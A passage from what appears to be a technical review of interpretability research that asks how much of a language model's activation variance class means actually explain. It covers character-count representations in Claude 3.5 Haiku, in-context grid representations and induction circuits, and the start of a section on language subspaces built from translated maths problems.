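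Abrahao used the same kind of measure in an earlier version of the study and reported a 145-fold improvement with model size. A factor of 64 of that improvement came from the larger models having more dimensions, and the standard measure showed no improvement. Wu and Papyan's trend might therefore come partly from the scale of the activations.

### Is the remaining variance stored context?

Abrahao attributes the lack of collapse to within-class variance storing context. The argument has a mathematical part, which Abrahao calls an information floor, and an empirical part.

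The floor is a proof for a category of two tokens, say "he" and "she". A language model scores a token by taking the dot product of the last activation with a vector for that token. Call the difference between the two scores the margin, and let R be the largest length allowed for the difference between the two token vectors. Let q be the probability of "he", given that the next token is one of the two, and let q̄ be its average over contexts. Finally, let I be the conditional information, which measures how far the context typically moves q away from q̄. Then

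within-category variance ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / R²

The proof has three steps. First, if context is informative about the choice, q must vary, with variance at least q̄(1 − q̄) I. Second, q is an S-shaped function of the margin with a slope of at most ¼, so the margin's variance is at least 16 times that of q. Third, the margin is a dot product with the activation, so dividing the margin's variance by R² gives a lower bound on the variance of the activations.

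For example, suppose q is 0.9 in half of the contexts and 0.1 in the other half. Then q̄ is 0.5 and I is 0.37 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), so the margin's variance must be at least 16 × 0.25 × 0.37 ≈ 1.5. The margin is 2.2 in the first half and −2.2 in the second, so its variance is 4.8.

Abrahao checked the lower bound on the margin's variance for 286 pairs of tokens in four models. It held for every pair, but because the inequality is already proved, this confirms the calculations and adds no support for the wider theory. The bound shows that some within-category variance is unavoidable, but the median variance was 21 times the bound, so it does not explain why there is so much. For categories of more than two tokens, Abrahao only conjectures a bound, which would become very weak for large categories.

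For each category, Abrahao estimated how much the context helps to choose among its tokens, beyond knowing how common each one is. This conditional information tended to be higher in categories whose token means were more spread out, a property Abrahao calls identity dispersion. The correlation across categories was positive in all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of grouping tokens, and was between 0.58 and 0.85 wherever there were more than ten categories.

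Both quantities come from the same model, so the correlation might only reflect that model's geometry. But there are good reasons to think the relationship is real. The correlation remained when Abrahao estimated the information from word counts instead, and one model's conditional information predicted another model's identity dispersion in all 12 pairings of the four models.

The correlation concerns only the smaller part of the variance, however. Neither the variance within tokens, which is 79–91% of the total, nor the total variance within a category had a consistent relationship with conditional information. Abrahao expected this, because an activation also holds context that matters for choices outside the category. That may well be right, but the correlation does not test it. It is still unknown whether the model uses most of its within-token variance.

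### Two false signs of structure

The earlier version of Abrahao's study claimed that neural collapse appears among categories of tokens. Abrahao withdrew it before review, after finding that some of the evidence would have looked much the same whatever the models had learned.

One piece of evidence was the average cosine between category means. Suppose K class means have equal length r after centring. They add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero too:

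0 = K r² + K(K − 1) r² × (mean cosine)

The mean cosine is therefore −1/(K − 1), whatever the network has learned. In neural collapse, the cosine between every pair of class means approaches this same value. For ten classes it is −0.111, and the earlier version took an observed average of about −0.10 as a sign of collapse. Random groupings of the same tokens gave averages at least as close to −0.111.

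Sets of vectors with the same average cosine can be spread very differently. If four vectors point from the center of a regular tetrahedron to its corners, every pair has a cosine of −1/3. Two opposite pairs, v and −v, and w and −w, with an angle of only 10° between v and w, lie almost on a single line, but their six cosines also average −1/3.

The two arrangements differ in the spread of their cosines, which have a standard deviation of 0 for the tetrahedron and about 0.93 for the near-line. Papyan and colleagues measured this spread and how far individual cosines lay from −1/(K − 1), so their result does not depend on the average cosine.

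The tight clustering of the categories was also misleading. Abrahao measured the variance within categories relative to the distances between them, then shuffled the tokens among the categories and measured again. By this measure, the real categories were 20–31 times tighter than the shuffled ones on a subset of the vocabulary, and 703–865 times tighter on the full vocabulary.

To test whether these ratios show that the models had learned distinct categories, Abrahao generated random points with the same covariance as the real data, so they had the same spread in every direction but no built-in clusters. The same procedure gave ratios of 12–25 and 458–769 on these points.

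Random data produce such high ratios because k-means divides any cloud of points into compact regions, whether or not there are gaps between them. Shuffling the tokens among the groups makes the group means nearly coincide, so the original groups look well separated by comparison. The shuffled means lie even closer together when each group has more tokens, which is probably why the ratios rose so much with vocabulary size.

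The real categories beat the random ones by a factor of only 1.1–1.75. The true advantage could be larger, because the random points match the covariance of the real data, which any real clusters would affect.

The 4–12% category share calls for similar caution, because k-means forms groups that make this share large and would produce a sizeable share even in a cloud of points without clusters. In OLMo-2-1B, grouping tokens by part of speech gave a peak share of 0.128, compared with 0.201 for k-means. The token-level b does not have this problem, because its labels come from the text.

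### Other layers, texts and classes

The range of 9–21% for b comes from one layer, one corpus and one choice of classes. The corpus may matter least, since the within-token share was 83–87% when Abrahao switched to a sample of the Pile, a more varied collection of text. Abrahao tested only models with at most 6.9 billion parameters, none of them trained to follow instructions.

In *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024) grouped activations from BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 by the token at the activation's own position, rather than by the next token. Across about 12 million activations per model, the variance between these classes shrank relative to the variance within them in deeper layers. This makes sense because an activation starts out as little more than a vector for its own token, and each layer adds information from the context.

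Individual tokens also differed a lot. In the sixth layer of BERT, the activations for "once" and "winked" had almost the same average squared length, about 490, but the variance around the class mean was 254 for "once" and 81 for "winked". The class mean therefore describes single activations much better for "winked" than for "once".

With the right classes, b can even be close to 1. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences that each followed one of a fixed set of hidden rules, such as rolls of dice with different biases. Once a sequence was long enough to reveal its rule, only the rule and the current token helped to predict the next token, and together they accounted for most of the variance in the activations.

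The same description failed when the sequences contained a hidden string of balanced brackets, because the next bracket can depend on the whole history. Ordinary text is more like these sequences, since a detail from many sentences earlier can change what comes next.

The share for next tokens is therefore a poor estimate of b for character counts, languages or any other label. Researchers need to measure b separately for each label, at the layer where they fitted the explanation.

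## Character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Gurnee and colleagues' study of character counts (published October 2025, archived January 2026) reports a high FVE for class means and several successful tests on single activations. Those tests measure how accurately one can read the count from an activation and how changing the activation affects the output. None measures how much of an activation's variance the count explains.

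### Counting characters and averaging activations

In text with a fixed line width, a language model has to predict line breaks as well as words. One of the study's prompts has lines of up to 50 characters and ends 42 characters into a line, where the next word should be "aluminum". The word does not fit, so the model should predict a line break. The model receives only a list of tokens, so it has to add up their lengths, infer the line width from earlier lines, and compare the space left with the length of the next word.

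The researchers removed the line breaks from varied prose and rewrapped it at 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters. Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the new breaks reliably by the third line. The researchers labelled every token with the number of characters since the last break and averaged the layer 2 activations for each count. Six components capture 95% of the variance in these 150 averages. In the first three components, the averages form a smooth curve that resembles a helix.

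The 95% does not apply to single activations, and the paper gives no figure for them. We cannot calculate one from the 95% alone. We would also need b for a prediction from the count, and both b and g for a projection onto the six directions. Another obstacle is that the PCA gave all 150 counts equal weight, but low counts are much more common because every line passes through them and only the widest text reaches the high ones.

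### Evidence from single activations

A linear probe predicts a label from a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates. Gurnee and colleagues trained one to predict the character count from activations after layer 1, and it had an R² of 0.985. R² has the same formula as FVE, but here it measures the variance explained in the character count, which is one number per token, rather than in the activations.

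An R² of 0.985 leaves 1.5% of the variance of the counts unexplained. If the counts were evenly spread from 1 to 150, their variance would be about 1,875, and 1.5% of that is 28. The square root of 28 gives a typical error of 5.3 characters. A set of 150 logistic probes, which together give a probability for each possible count, had a similar root-mean-square error of 5. With errors of this size, a token at character 42 is often hard to tell from one at character 47, which shows that the activations for neighbouring counts overlap.

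The researchers also found sparse features that represent the character count. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, with a dictionary of 10 million features. Ten of these respond smoothly to the count, each over its own range. At the end of the aluminum prompt, for instance, one feature that covers roughly 35 to 55 characters is active along with another that covers 45 to 65. The ranges get wider as the count increases.

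To check that the ten features capture the curve, the researchers rebuilt each activation from these features alone, averaged the rebuilt vectors for each count, and compared these averages with the original class means. The two curves were close. Although the features respond to individual tokens, the researchers again compared only averages, so the result does not show how well the ten features rebuild any one activation.

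A later test did apply geometry found in averages to single activations. The researchers averaged activations near the end of the model for each number of characters remaining and each length of the next token. In three dimensions, a plane separated the combinations in which the token fits from those in which it does not. They then used this plane to predict line breaks on real data. Its AUC was 0.91, meaning that it ranks a random position with a line break above a random position without one 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the errors come from the model's own uncertainty about the next word. Like the probes, the plane shows only that the relevant quantity can be read from single activations.

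### Why a readable variable can explain little variance

A linear probe's accuracy depends on what share of the variance in one weighted sum of the activation's coordinates comes from the count. FVE is the explained share of the whole activation's variance. If we added a thousand coordinates of unrelated information to every activation, the probe could give them zero weight and keep its R², but the FVE of any explanation based on the count would fall.

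A probe can also cancel unrelated information that sits in the same coordinates as the count. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, z + 10t and 10t, where z is the character count and t is the topic. The variables z and t are independent, and each is rescaled to have a variance of 1. The total variance of the activation is then 101 + 100 = 201. Averaging over topics removes t, so the class mean for each count is (z, 0).

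| Measurement on single activations | Score |
|---|---|
| FVE of the exact class means | 1/201 ≈ 0.005 |
| FVE of a projection onto the line through the class means | 101/201 ≈ 0.50 |
| R² for the count, using the first coordinate | 1/101 ≈ 0.01 |
| R² for the count, using the first coordinate minus the second | 1 |

The count explains half a percent of the variance, but subtracting one coordinate from the other recovers it perfectly. The class means lie along a different direction from the one that is best for reading the count. Projecting onto the class-mean direction gives an FVE of 0.50, but nearly all of that comes from the topic.

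An R² of 0.985 is therefore compatible with almost any b. It means the character count explains nearly all the variance along one well-chosen direction, but that direction might contain 10% of the total variance or 0.001%.

Class means and readout directions also differ in Haiku. When Gurnee and colleagues ran PCA on the weights of their 150 logistic probes, six components captured 82% of the variance, compared with 95% for the class means.

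### Removing and replacing the count

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so one experiment tested whether Haiku uses the six-dimensional subspace by setting each activation's projection onto it to zero at one early layer. This made predictions much worse when the next token was a line break and had little effect on other tokens. For comparison, the experiment also removed a random subspace of the same size.

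The selective damage is also indirect evidence that the six directions hold little information about topic or grammar that the model uses, since removing such information should have harmed its predictions of ordinary words. However, the test cannot detect variance that the model doesn't use, so it does not give a value for g. The researchers warn that a subspace found by PCA may carry other features, but they consider this less likely here because the count is active on nearly every token.

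In a second experiment, they changed the count in the aluminum prompt. If a is the original activation, μ₄₂ the mean for its actual count and μ_c the mean for some other count c, the new activation is

a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

This replaces the class mean but keeps the activation's own deviation from it, which contains everything specific to this prompt. The researchers did this at three neighbouring layers for the last two tokens, setting the earlier token's count six characters lower to keep the two consistent. Changing the activations only within the six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. The published result is for one prompt, but it is good evidence that differences between class means affect the model's output on a single input, whatever share of the variance they represent.

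The subspace becomes important gradually during training. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer to predict line breaks and removed its character-count subspace at different stages. Removing it had no effect early on, but hurt performance more as the curve of counts took shape.

### Comparing the 95% with a random walk

If the variance of the 150 class means were spread evenly, six components would capture only 4% of it. For ordered classes such as character counts, a fairer baseline accounts for the similarity between neighbouring means.

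A random walk is a simple model of that similarity. In this model, the mean for each count is the mean for the previous count plus a step in a new random direction. No direction is favored in advance, and the 150 points still span 149 dimensions. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, calculated what PCA finds in such a walk. They were studying the path of a network's weights during training, but the mathematics applies to any ordered set of vectors.

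When the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, random steps are nearly at right angles to one another. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between two points is then proportional to the number of steps between them, and these distances fix the shares that PCA finds. The k-th component turns out to be a cosine wave that completes k/2 cycles over the walk, with a variance proportional to 1/k². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6,

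share of component k = 6 / (π²k²)

The first component captures 61% of the variance, the first three 83% and the first six 91%. Reaching 95% takes 12 components. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and their results closely matched the formula. For 150 points, the exact eigenvalues and the limiting formula both give 90.7% for six components.

Haiku's class means are therefore only slightly more concentrated than a random walk. Six components leave 5% of their variance unexplained, compared with 9% for the walk. If the random steps tended to be larger in some directions than others, as they probably would be in a real network, six components would capture more than 91% of the walk's variance and the difference would be even smaller.

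A random walk may be too demanding a baseline, though, because its points keep getting further apart as the number of steps between them grows. In Haiku, the cosine between two class means falls below zero as the counts move apart and then rises again, a pattern the researchers call ringing. Variance is less concentrated in walks with a constant pull towards a centre, which Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also analysed. For example, if the correlation between two means fell by a factor of e for every ten characters between them, six components would capture only about 55% of the variance. The right baseline depends on how quickly the similarity between counts fades.

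The shape of the curve is no better evidence than the 95%. Plotting one principal component of a random walk against another also gives smooth, looping curves that look meaningful. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) describes the same effect in neuroscience, where PCA produces oscillating components from almost any data that change smoothly over time or space.

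Gurnee and colleagues accept much of this mathematics. They show that ripples appear whenever points that resemble only their neighbours are squeezed into a few dimensions, and that plain sine and cosine waves explain at most 10% less of the variance than the principal components. They see the ripples as an efficient compromise that keeps counts distinguishable without using many dimensions. The statistics of text could also produce such curves. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives a similar open loop for historical years from how often words occur together.

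So the 95% of variance explained and the rippling curve are weak evidence that the model has developed a special geometry for counting. But neighbouring classes in a random walk are similar by construction. If the model's activations carried no information about position, the means for counts 42 and 43 would be no more alike than those for 42 and 142. The baseline also doesn't weaken the evidence from the probes or the causal tests, which would be just as convincing if six components had captured 70% of the variance.

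### Reproductions in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the analysis on seven models with public weights, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. For each model, it chose the layer where a linear probe best predicted the character count, then ran PCA on that layer's class means.

| Model | Linear probe R² | Variance of class means in three components |
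|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

Every model except GPT-2 exceeds the random walk's 83%. Among those six, the models with the highest FVE for class means tend to have the least accurate probes. This may be because the path must curve more sharply to separate nearby counts, which spreads the variance over more components. Six models measured at different layers are too few to establish this, but they do show that a high FVE for class means does not guarantee that a probe can read the count accurately.

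A model may be able to count even if a linear probe reads the count poorly. A linear probe works best if the count increases steadily along one direction, and a curved representation may not have such a direction. The Gemma-3 models that T-Tech tested predicted 64–75% of line breaks correctly, while the GPT-2 models predicted 12–20%.

Two features of the reproduction make its results harder to interpret. First, all the text had the same line width, so the number of characters used and the number remaining always added up to 150, and the results don't show which of the two a model represents. Second, the figure for Pythia-160M comes from layer 3, where Delisle and Tan found about 93% of the variance of single activations along one direction. Averages over randomly labelled tokens would also vary mostly along that direction, so a comparison with shuffled labels would be useful there.

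T-Tech also measured how the class means rotate in the plane of the first two components. In Llama-3.1-8B, 99% of the steps from one count to the next turned the same way, by 1.94° on average, or about 290° in total. The first two components of a random walk trace a parabola around the centre, and by the formula above this also turns the same way at every step, through about 233° in total. An ordered set of classes would therefore show a consistent direction anyway.

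Other ordered quantities give mixed results. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) studied bracket depth, code indentation, table position and the size of numbers in three models. They state that PCA on class means describes only the class centres, and that single tokens need not lie near the same line or curve.

For bracket depth, one component captured over 90% of the variance of the class means, but probes identified the depth of new tokens only 53–57% of the time. The probes were at least 99% accurate on their training data, so they had mostly memorised it. In Gemma-2-2B, the mean for depth 0 pointed in a different direction from the rest, while the means for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical. A single distant class can produce a dominant first component even if the other classes are in no particular order. For indentation, the first component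 captured only around half of the variance, but accuracy on new tokens was about 94%.

Haiku and another model compare the character count with the line width in the same way, using attention heads. These components select earlier tokens by comparing a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier one. In the residual stream, the probe directions for counts and line widths have a cosine of at most about 0.25. After a head's weights transform these directions into queries and keys, each count has a cosine close to 1 with a slightly larger width. The low cosine in the residual stream was therefore a poor guide to how closely the directions would align in the head.

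In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026), Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen found the same arrangement in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct when the model had to end a string at the right length. They centred the keys and queries before computing cosine similarities, so a shared offset cannot explain the match.

Todd and colleagues come closest to reporting an FVE for single activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, three components captured 96.8% of the variance of the class means at layer 5, and a linear probe had an R² of 0.86. They then fitted an ideal helix, with one point per count, to individual tokens with counts from 20 to 150, and the helix explained 69% of the variance.

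That 69% applies to three coordinates, each the output of a probe trained to read the count, not to all 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream. The helix gives every token with the same count the same position, so its score cannot exceed b. This means b is at least 0.69 within those coordinates, but it could be far lower in the full residual stream. The fit also depends on the range of counts, and it fell to 18% with counts up to 300.

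The three probe directions fit the helix, but the model's line breaks depended more on the top three components of the class means. Removing those components raised the average line-break error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters at a width of 150, while removing the probe directions had little effect at widths up to 150, presumably because other directions also carry the count. When Todd and colleagues trained the model to follow the helix more closely, the fit rose to 93% and the average error over all widths fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. But copying just the improved helix coordinates into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9, so most of the improvement came from changes outside those three coordinates.

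## Words arranged on a grid within a prompt

A geometry can also form within a single prompt. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, gave Llama-3.1-8B long lists of unrelated words whose order followed a hidden grid. As the list grew, the words' average activations became arranged like that grid. They concluded that the model reorganises its representations to fit the prompt. A later reply explains the same arrangement by a simple copying mechanism and the effect of averaging.

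### The hidden grid

Each of 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", has a random place on a 4×4 grid. A random walk moves repeatedly from the current word to one of its neighbours, the words directly above, below, left and right, each with equal probability. The prompt is only the sequence of visited words, up to 1,400 of them. At each position the model predicts the next word, and its accuracy is the total probability it gives to the current word's neighbours. Spreading the probability evenly over the 16 words would give an accuracy of 0.19, because a word has three neighbours on average. Llama's accuracy reaches about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 words.

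Park and colleagues took the residual stream after layer 26 of 32. They ran 16 walks, each starting from a different word, and averaged each word's activations over the latest 50 positions of all the walks, or about 50 activations per word. PCA on the 16 averages showed little structure early in the prompt. Later, the first two components placed the words on a slightly distorted grid, with neighbours close together. Rings and hexagonal lattices gave similar results. When the words were days of the week on a shuffled ring, the first two components showed the calendar order and the third and fourth showed the shuffled ring.

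They measured the fit with Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between the average activations of neighbouring words. This energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb. They also proved that if a set of vectors minimises this energy without collapsing to a point, its principal components reproduce an ideal layout of the graph. The cosines between the actual components and this layout were 0.950 and 0.954 for the grid, 0.942 and 0.930 for the ring, and about 0.75 for the hexagonal lattice.

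Each of these cosines compares two lists of numbers, with one coordinate per word. They measure how well the class averages are arranged, not how close individual activations are to their averages. Park and colleagues don't report the FVE of the two components for either class averages or single activations.

### Copying with induction circuits

A model can do well on this task without any map. Arditi (2026) argues in the blog post *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that Llama relies on a well-known copying mechanism that uses two kinds of attention head.

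A previous-token head copies information from the previous position to the current one. In "apple bird", the activation at "bird" then also records that "apple" came before it. When "apple" appears again, an induction head at that position attends to earlier positions that record "apple" as the previous word. One of them holds "bird", so the head raises the probability of "bird" as the next word. Together the two heads form an induction circuit, which predicts words that followed the current word earlier in the prompt. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours on the grid, so every word copied this way is a valid next word.

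Arditi tested this by setting the outputs of chosen heads to zero. To choose the heads, Arditi ranked all 1,024 in the model by their attention patterns on repeated random sequences.

| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
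| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

With the top induction heads gone, accuracy still improved as the prompt grew. With the top previous-token heads gone, it stopped improving.

Park and colleagues had considered copying as an explanation and rejected it. On a grid of 25 words, a perfect copier that needs to see a word only once would score about 98% after 100 words, whereas Llama improved slowly at first and then faster. This rules out a perfect copier, but a real induction circuit may need many examples before it outweighs the model's other predictions. The ablations are strong evidence that Llama does the task mostly by copying.

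Removing the 32 induction heads more than halved accuracy but left the grid visible in the PCA plot. Removing the 32 previous-token heads destroyed the grid. Arditi judged both plots by eye.

### How mixing neighbours produces a grid

If previous-token heads add information about the previous word to each activation, the average activation for "apple" contains some information about each of the words that came directly before it, which are its neighbours on the grid. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) found the same kind of mixing in a two-layer transformer with an induction circuit, where each position's activation carries information about a pair of neighbouring items.

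To test whether mixing is enough to produce the picture, Arditi gave each of the 16 words a random vector with 4,096 coordinates. PCA on these vectors showed no structure. Arditi then added to each vector the average of its grid neighbours' vectors. After this single step, PCA showed a clear grid.

A small model shows what averaging contributes. It is only an illustration, and real activations contain much more. Suppose that

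activation = current word's vector + previous word's vector

and that all word vectors have length 1 and lie at right angles. A word in the middle of the grid has four neighbours, n₁ to n₄, and over a long walk each is equally likely to come just before it. Every activation for that word contains exactly one of them. The class mean contains

(n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + n₄)/4

The squared length of this vector is 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4, so its length is 1/2. Its dot product with n₁ is 1/4, so the cosine between them is (1/4)/(1 × 1/2) = 0.5. The mean therefore has only a quarter of the squared length of the single neighbour that an activation contains. The other three quarters vary between visits and average out.

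The full grid appears in the class averages but not in any single activation. A class mean blends a word's four neighbours equally, while none of the activations averaged to produce it does. A set of 16 activations, one for each word, would reflect at most 16 of the grid's 24 links.

Cosine similarities change in the same way. Without centring, the mean activations for two adjacent words in the middle of the grid have a cosine of 0.4, and those for two diagonally adjacent words have a cosine of 0.1. Two single activations can only have a cosine of 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how many word vectors they share.

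For the whole 4×4 grid, the small model gives these scores:

| Explanation | Applied to | FVE |
|---|---|---|
| First two components of the class means | Class means | 0.37 |
| The same two components | Single activations | 0.25 |
| Exact mean for each word | Single activations | 0.62 |
| Exact mean for each pair of current and previous word | Single activations | 1 |

Without mixing, the first score would be 2/15, or 0.13, because 16 centred vectors at right angles spread their variance evenly over 15 dimensions. The third score is the between-class share b, which is 0.62. The other 38% of the variance all comes from the previous word, so adding that word to the label explains all the variance. Averaging four independent activations per word would raise the explainable share from 0.62 to 0.87.

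The small model also reproduces details that Park and colleagues reported. With the axes aligned, its first two components have a cosine of 0.99 with the ideal layout, so the observed 0.95 is not evidence of anything beyond mixing. Its grid is compressed near the edges, as theirs was, with outer gaps about half as wide as the central ones.

### Single activations on the grid

Arditi also plotted single activations, projecting those from the last 200 positions of a 1,400-word walk onto the plane found from the class means. Activations for the same word formed separate clusters depending on the previous word. For example, where "math" followed "plane", the activations tended to lie between the averages for "plane" and "math". This is good evidence for mixing, although the plot covers only two dimensions and Arditi gives no FVE for it.

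Arditi acknowledges that the simple version of the argument does not explain why the grid becomes clear only after many words, since previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt. Averaging too few activations cannot fully explain the delay, because Park and colleagues used about 50 per average. Arditi also notes that real heads transform what they copy, so they cannot simply add one word's vector to another's.

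Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) offer an explanation for the timing in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*. In their simplified transformer, part of the attention at each position spreads over all earlier appearances of the current word's neighbours, so the network itself averages over neighbours at every layer. They prove that a given word's activations converge to a single point, and that their distance from it at position k is at most a constant divided by √k. Repeated averaging also suppresses differences between neighbours and preserves the broad layout of the graph.

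The proof assumes four types of attention pattern. Yang and colleagues checked real models and found that these types covered more than 70% of attention connections.

The two explanations predict different things about single activations. In the small model, the researcher averages the activations, and b stays at 0.62 however long the prompt is. In Yang and colleagues' theory, the network itself does the averaging, so each activation late in the prompt already contains the blend of neighbours and b approaches 1. Arditi's clusters are still separate after 1,200 words, which is evidence against full convergence. Both could be happening, with some heads copying the latest word and others averaging over many.

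### Does the model use the grid?

Park and colleagues also edited single activations. They took the activation of the last word in the prompt and replaced its coordinates along the first two components with those of another word's average. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, or 68% with three components, compared with 17% without the edit. They describe the causal relationship as strong but incomplete.

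Directions found in averages changed the output on single inputs, as with the character-count edits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. This effect does not require the model to have a map of the grid. In the small model, the two components are combinations of word vectors, so moving an activation along them makes it resemble another word's activation. An induction circuit could then copy what followed that word.

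The same problem affects an experiment in Ransome's *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (2026). Removing a three-dimensional subspace that contained the grid lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing a random subspace left it at 89.7%. Removing the top 32 previous-token heads lowered accuracy to 28%, and removing the subspace as well lowered it to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected by chance. Ransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how these heads help.

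That may be right, but a random subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space contains almost no information about the 16 words. A fairer comparison would remove a random subspace of the span of the 16 class means, which would also erase some information about the current word.

Ransome found the subspace by pooling the top two components from each of ten runs and applying PCA again. Three dimensions explained 93.3% of the variation among these component directions, not among activations. The subspace stayed nearly the same across walks on one layout and changed almost completely when the same words moved to new places. Neighbour mixing predicts this, because a word's place on the grid determines how much its vector contributes to each component.

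In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) make the most extensive case for a real map. They gave Llama prompts that alternated between walks on a grid and walks on a ring, both using the same 16 words. When the two were mixed equally, PCA on the class means showed the grid and the ring in orthogonal subspaces. They argue that copying would have produced a single blend of the two.

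This part of the evidence is weak because principal components are always at right angles, and averages that include both kinds of walk can show both shapes even if each activation reflects only one. Normalised Dirichlet energy should fall as the graph emerges, but it was 0.785 in short prompts and 0.828 ± 0.076 at 1,400 words.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues' interventions used single activations and are more informative. They paired a grid prompt with a ring prompt that ended in the same word, then replaced the ring prompt's final activation with the grid prompt's. On a scale where 0 is the ring prompt's original preference and 1 is the grid prompt's, the preference after replacement was 0.598 at layer 16, 0.860 at layer 26 and 0.987 at layer 30. By layer 26, the replacement also led the model to favour grid neighbours that had never appeared next to the final word in the ring prompt. The researchers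 take this as a sign that the activation carries more than copied transitions.

However, those pairs did appear in the grid prompt, where a walk of 1,400 words includes each of the grid's 24 links about 58 times. An induction circuit could have copied the right neighbours there, and the late activation would then carry over the finished prediction.

The steering experiment by Kowalyshyn and colleagues is harder to explain by copying. They subtracted the average final activation in ring prompts from the average in grid prompts and added five times the difference to new ring prompts. This recovered 0.449 of the grid preference, compared with 0.019 for a random vector of the same length and −0.006 for a vector computed from shuffled labels. Adding the same vector for every current word therefore shifted predictions towards the grid. Word frequency could explain some of the effect, since grid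 walks visit central words twice as often as corner words, while ring walks visit all words equally. The vector had a much smaller effect on neighbours that the ring prompt had never shown next to the final word. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and a representation of the whole graph operate together.

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested whether three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B can use the grid for anything else. After a walk, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the one two steps below it, and asked for a new case. Accuracy was only about 40% on the 4×4 grid. For a one-step rule, guessing a neighbour at random would score 33%. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so the rule was not the main difficulty.

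Even predicting the next step became unreliable when the walk was in the user's message and the model had to answer in a separate reply. But the class means still showed the grid as clearly as when the model continued the walk. Lepori and colleagues call such representations largely "inert". An induction circuit would fail in a similar way, because it responds to the word at the current position, and formatting tokens separate that position from the walk.

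Solved examples can lead a model to make more use of the grid. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put up to 32 solved examples, each with its own walk and assignment of words, before the same kind of two-step question. Accuracy improved in all three Qwen3 models they examined most closely. A probe could recover the graph equally well with and without the examples, but removing the graph's directions from the activations hurt performance more when the examples were present, relative to removing random directions. They describe the use of the graph as greater but "still partial", and note that shortcuts such as eliminating candidates also contribute to the gains.

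### Observations that would separate the explanations

The simplest measurement is b at several prompt lengths, with activations labeled first by the current word alone and then by the current and previous words together. If the picture comes mainly from the previous word, b for the current word alone should level off well below b for both words. If the network builds a stable position for each word, b for the current word alone should keep rising as prompts get longer, and including the previous word should increase it less and less. This requires only the activations that researchers already average.

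Another test uses words whose grid neighbours do not come just before them. Among these words, the grid should fade if it comes from simple mixing, but remain if the model stores each word's position. Lepori and colleagues found that the grid was less clear among words in the rule examples, where the preceding word is not a neighbour. But Matsutani and colleagues found that it became clearer among such words as they added solved examples, even though the final question, and so the text just before each word, stayed the same. Previous-token mixing alone does not explain that change.

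Their walks also had commas between the words, so the token before each word was a comma. The probe still recovered the graph. Information about the previous word could have passed through the comma's activation, but that takes at least two copying steps instead of one.

Another test is to check how early the grid appears, by averaging activations from the tenth position over thousands of short walks on the same layout. If one round of mixing produces the grid, it should appear even there, whereas a map that the model infers from the prompt should need more context.

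The unseen links in Kowalyshyn and colleagues' experiment were missing from only one of the two prompts. A stricter test of copying would leave one link out of the walk entirely, so that "plane" and "math" are neighbours on the grid but never appear side by side. If a model still gave "math" a high probability after "plane", it would have to be using the shape of the grid. A low probability would be harder to interpret, because the model could be copying or could have built an accurate map of a grid without that link.

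## Language subspaces built from averages and from matched problems

When the classes are languages, translating an input changes its class but keeps its content. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) used translated maths problems to build the same kind of subspace twice, once from language means and once from how each problem's activations change between languages. Comparing the two can show whether a difference between class means also appears in individual problems.

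### Two ways to find a language subspace

The problems come from two collections. MATH supplies 7,500 competition problems, machine-translated from English into ten other languages. MGSM supplies 250 grade-school problems with professional translations into the same eleven languages. For four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the researchers took the residual stream at the final token of the prompt, once the model has read the whole problem. Write h(i, s) for the activation of problem i in language s. A translation difference is then

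v = h(i, t) − h(i, s)

and each problem has 55 of them, one for every pair of languages.

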